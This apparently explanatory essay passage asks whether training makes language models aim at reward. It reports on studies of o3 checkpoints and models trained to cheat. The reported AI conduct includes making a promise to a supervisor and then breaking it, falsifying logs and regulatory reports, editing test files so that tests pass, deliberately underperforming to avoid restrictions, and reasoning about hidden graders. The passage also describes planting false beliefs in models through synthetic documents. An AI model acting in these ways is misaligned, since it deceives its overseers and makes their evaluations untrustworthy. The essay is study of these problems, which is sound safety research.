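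He does expect intelligent agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, and he allows that training on many kinds of task could strengthen thoughts about reward because such thoughts help with every task. He also says he had not analysed agents that start as language models. This gap matters because language models are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can already be present for that training to strengthen.

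### The case that training favours an aim at reward

The strongest objection is in the first reply posted under the essay. An agent that understands its situation well will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects will earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so over time training should favour the reward-seeking policy.

Suppose the invoice-repair agent works on 100 programs, and five of them have a faulty test that rejects every correct repair. Under the +1/0 schedule, an agent that aims at correct repairs scores at most 95. An agent that aims at reward can score 100 by writing whatever the faulty tests accept, but an agent with a habit of satisfying tests can too, so the higher score alone doesn't show an aim at reward. If other tasks are graded by human ratings or a second model, though, an aim at reward still applies to every task, while the habit applies only to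 those graded by tests.

Steve Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, argues that what an agent values can depend on its early experience. If reward and task completion nearly always coincide at first, the agent may come to value completing tasks, earning reward, or both. An agent that already values completing tasks might avoid experiences that would change what it values. Lukas Finnveden replies that this is plausible if reward and the task diverge only in extreme cases, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward. If they differ slightly all the time, the agent can almost always earn a little more by predicting the grader. Byrnes answers that this small gain may not determine which policy the agent learns, because other parts of training can favour one that earns slightly less.

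If overreach doesn't reduce reward, then reward departs from what the developer wants on every task where overreach helps. By Finnveden's argument, these are the tasks where a model benefits most from aiming at reward. But a model that overreaches out of habit would earn the same reward, so the argument can't show which kind of model training produces.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

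Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The CoastRunners boat that circled for points earned a lot of reward, but it wasn't reward-seeking in this sense because it had no concept of a grader.

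This definition doesn't require the model to value reward for its own sake. Turner denies a stronger claim, that training will generally produce agents that reliably choose reward when they can either get reward or complete the task, but not both. A model can be reward-seeking without making that choice.

While the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's wishes. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader, using a method called synthetic document finetuning:

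1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks.
2. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. The model under study trains to predict the text of these documents, much as it first learned from ordinary text.

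The documents describe what the grader prefers but never how AI models behave, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour from them. It might still infer that users like single quotation marks too, and write them to please the users. To rule this out, the researchers added an equal number of documents in which another party prefers double quotation marks. That party was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. They then trained a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped, and compared the copies:

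grader gap = rate of single quotation marks when the grader prefers them − rate when the other party prefers them

If one copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. To average over several coding habits, the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). This gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 1% to 5% counts about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%.

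They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader before the training. Comparing versions of one model is therefore more informative than relying on a single gap.

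### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint with different beliefs and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. When the grader was one of the two parties, the average gap in its favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

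Besides the harmless case of quotation marks, the researchers tested a case of overreach. An agent needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool in order to get the necessary access. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

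| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did when it believed that the grader rewards completion, so it may already have held that belief. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the agent could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large gap for the late one.

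In its written reasoning on one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership objects to broken commitments, predicted that the grader would run unit tests, and decided to deceive the supervisor. In another test, it remembered which quotation marks the grader preferred but not which the leadership preferred. Across the four main sets of tasks, the checkpoints' reasoning almost never mentioned any party's preferences except the grader's. A large gap therefore shows that beliefs about the grader affect the model's behaviour, but not that the model knowingly defies its developer each time.

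All the evidence of growth comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Each result also comes from a single trained copy. The researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, and the rates stayed within 6 percentage points of one another, although the five runs shared most of their documents. Variation of that size could matter for the 16-point gap at the early checkpoint, but not for the 78-point gap at the late one.

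### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that rewarded any solution passing the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how closely each model followed the grader's supposed preference for how to build lists in Python. On average over the three opposing parties, the gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

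The documents never mentioned editing tests, and the style of a list has nothing to do with cheating, so the training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something broader than a habit of changing test files. But the comparison used the original models, not copies trained on the same tasks with tests they couldn't edit, so it can't separate the effect of rewarding the cheating from the effect of more reinforcement learning on code.

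### Reasoning about graders, and what it implies for released models

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines what models wrote about graders during the same o3 capability training. Metagaming means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt, such as hidden tests. It became more common on both alignment and capability tests. On a log-falsification task, it increased even though the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

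Misconduct did not increase along with this reasoning. In a survey where the model could give a safety board false answers, it reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. A model's awareness of grading can also be absent from its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

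Because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, their results show what capability training can produce, not how the released model behaves. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on some of its tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
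| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The later training nearly eliminated falsified logs, but deliberate underperformance still became more common. OpenAI can't yet tell whether, in the first test, o3 stopped relying on thoughts about oversight or only stopped writing them down. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Metagaming seems rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

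The researchers measured the grader gap only in the o3 checkpoints from before safety training, so none of these figures is a grader gap. But the original gaps of two released models, 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2 points for Kimi K2.5, suggest that released models differ widely.

### Payoffs stated in a prompt

A simpler test of whether models treat reward as pay is to state a payoff in the prompt and see how they respond. In Ornia and colleagues' coin game, reasoning models that were given time to reason adjusted their gambling to the number of rounds left. But when Mohamadi and colleagues warned models about penalties, the models still almost never abstained. Models can evidently use stated payoffs to solve a gambling game and yet largely ignore them when answering other questions.

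Neither result shows how a model responds to a reward used to train it. A stated payoff is part of the text the model reads and does not change its parameters. The model's response depends on what earlier training taught it to do with such text. In the coin game, a model may simply be solving an arithmetic problem for the user.

When a researcher states a payoff in points, the model can't collect or spend the points, loses nothing it owns if the game goes badly, and can't enforce the terms if the researcher ignores them. A person playing for imaginary money is in a similar position and may play boldly for that reason.

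Stated rewards can also mislead researchers who are looking for reward-seeking. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a note about a grader that rewarded even ones. The late o3 checkpoint gave an even number. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model did what users wanted because it predicted the real graders would reward this. A model can therefore ignore a stated reward because it is seeking a different one. The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each response is.

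### What this means for reward floors and penalties

Suppose the repair agent again chooses between the careful edit and the drastic rewrite that sometimes wipes the files. The rewrite gets more reward under the +1/0 schedule, and the careful edit gets more if wiped files score −5. The table shows what a purely reward-seeking agent and an agent with fixed habits would do after training.

| Score for wiped files in training | Score the agent now expects | Reward-seeking agent | Agent with fixed habits |
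|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rewrite | Rewrite |
| 0 | −5 | Careful edit | Rewrite |
| −5 | −5 | Careful edit | Careful edit |
| −5 | 0 | Rewrite | Careful edit |

A reward-seeking agent and an agent with fixed habits behave differently only when the score they expect differs from the one used in training. If the reward-seeking agent expects a floor on its score, it will gamble even if no floor exists, much as a paid programmer would if promised that she would never have to cover a loss. The agent with fixed habits gambles only if training reinforced gambling. Agents do sometimes misunderstand how they are scored, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where they disguised their cheating from a scorer they had misunderstood.

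Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about which behaviour the grader prefers, not about how much a failure reduces reward, so their results don't show that models would follow this table. The same method could test whether they would. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders score all failures alike, and another on documents saying that graders subtract more for serious damage. They would then give both copies tasks with a risky option and no stated payoffs.

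The answer also affects how a developer can correct the agent. A reward-seeking agent may become careful as soon as it believes the grader penalises damage, without more training. It may also return to the rewrite once it concludes that nobody is scoring it. An agent with fixed habits needs further training to give up the rewrite, but a careful habit can last when no grader is present. Real models probably combine the two. A developer can test for this by comparing how the agent behaves when it expects a penalty with how it behaves when it believes its work is unscored.
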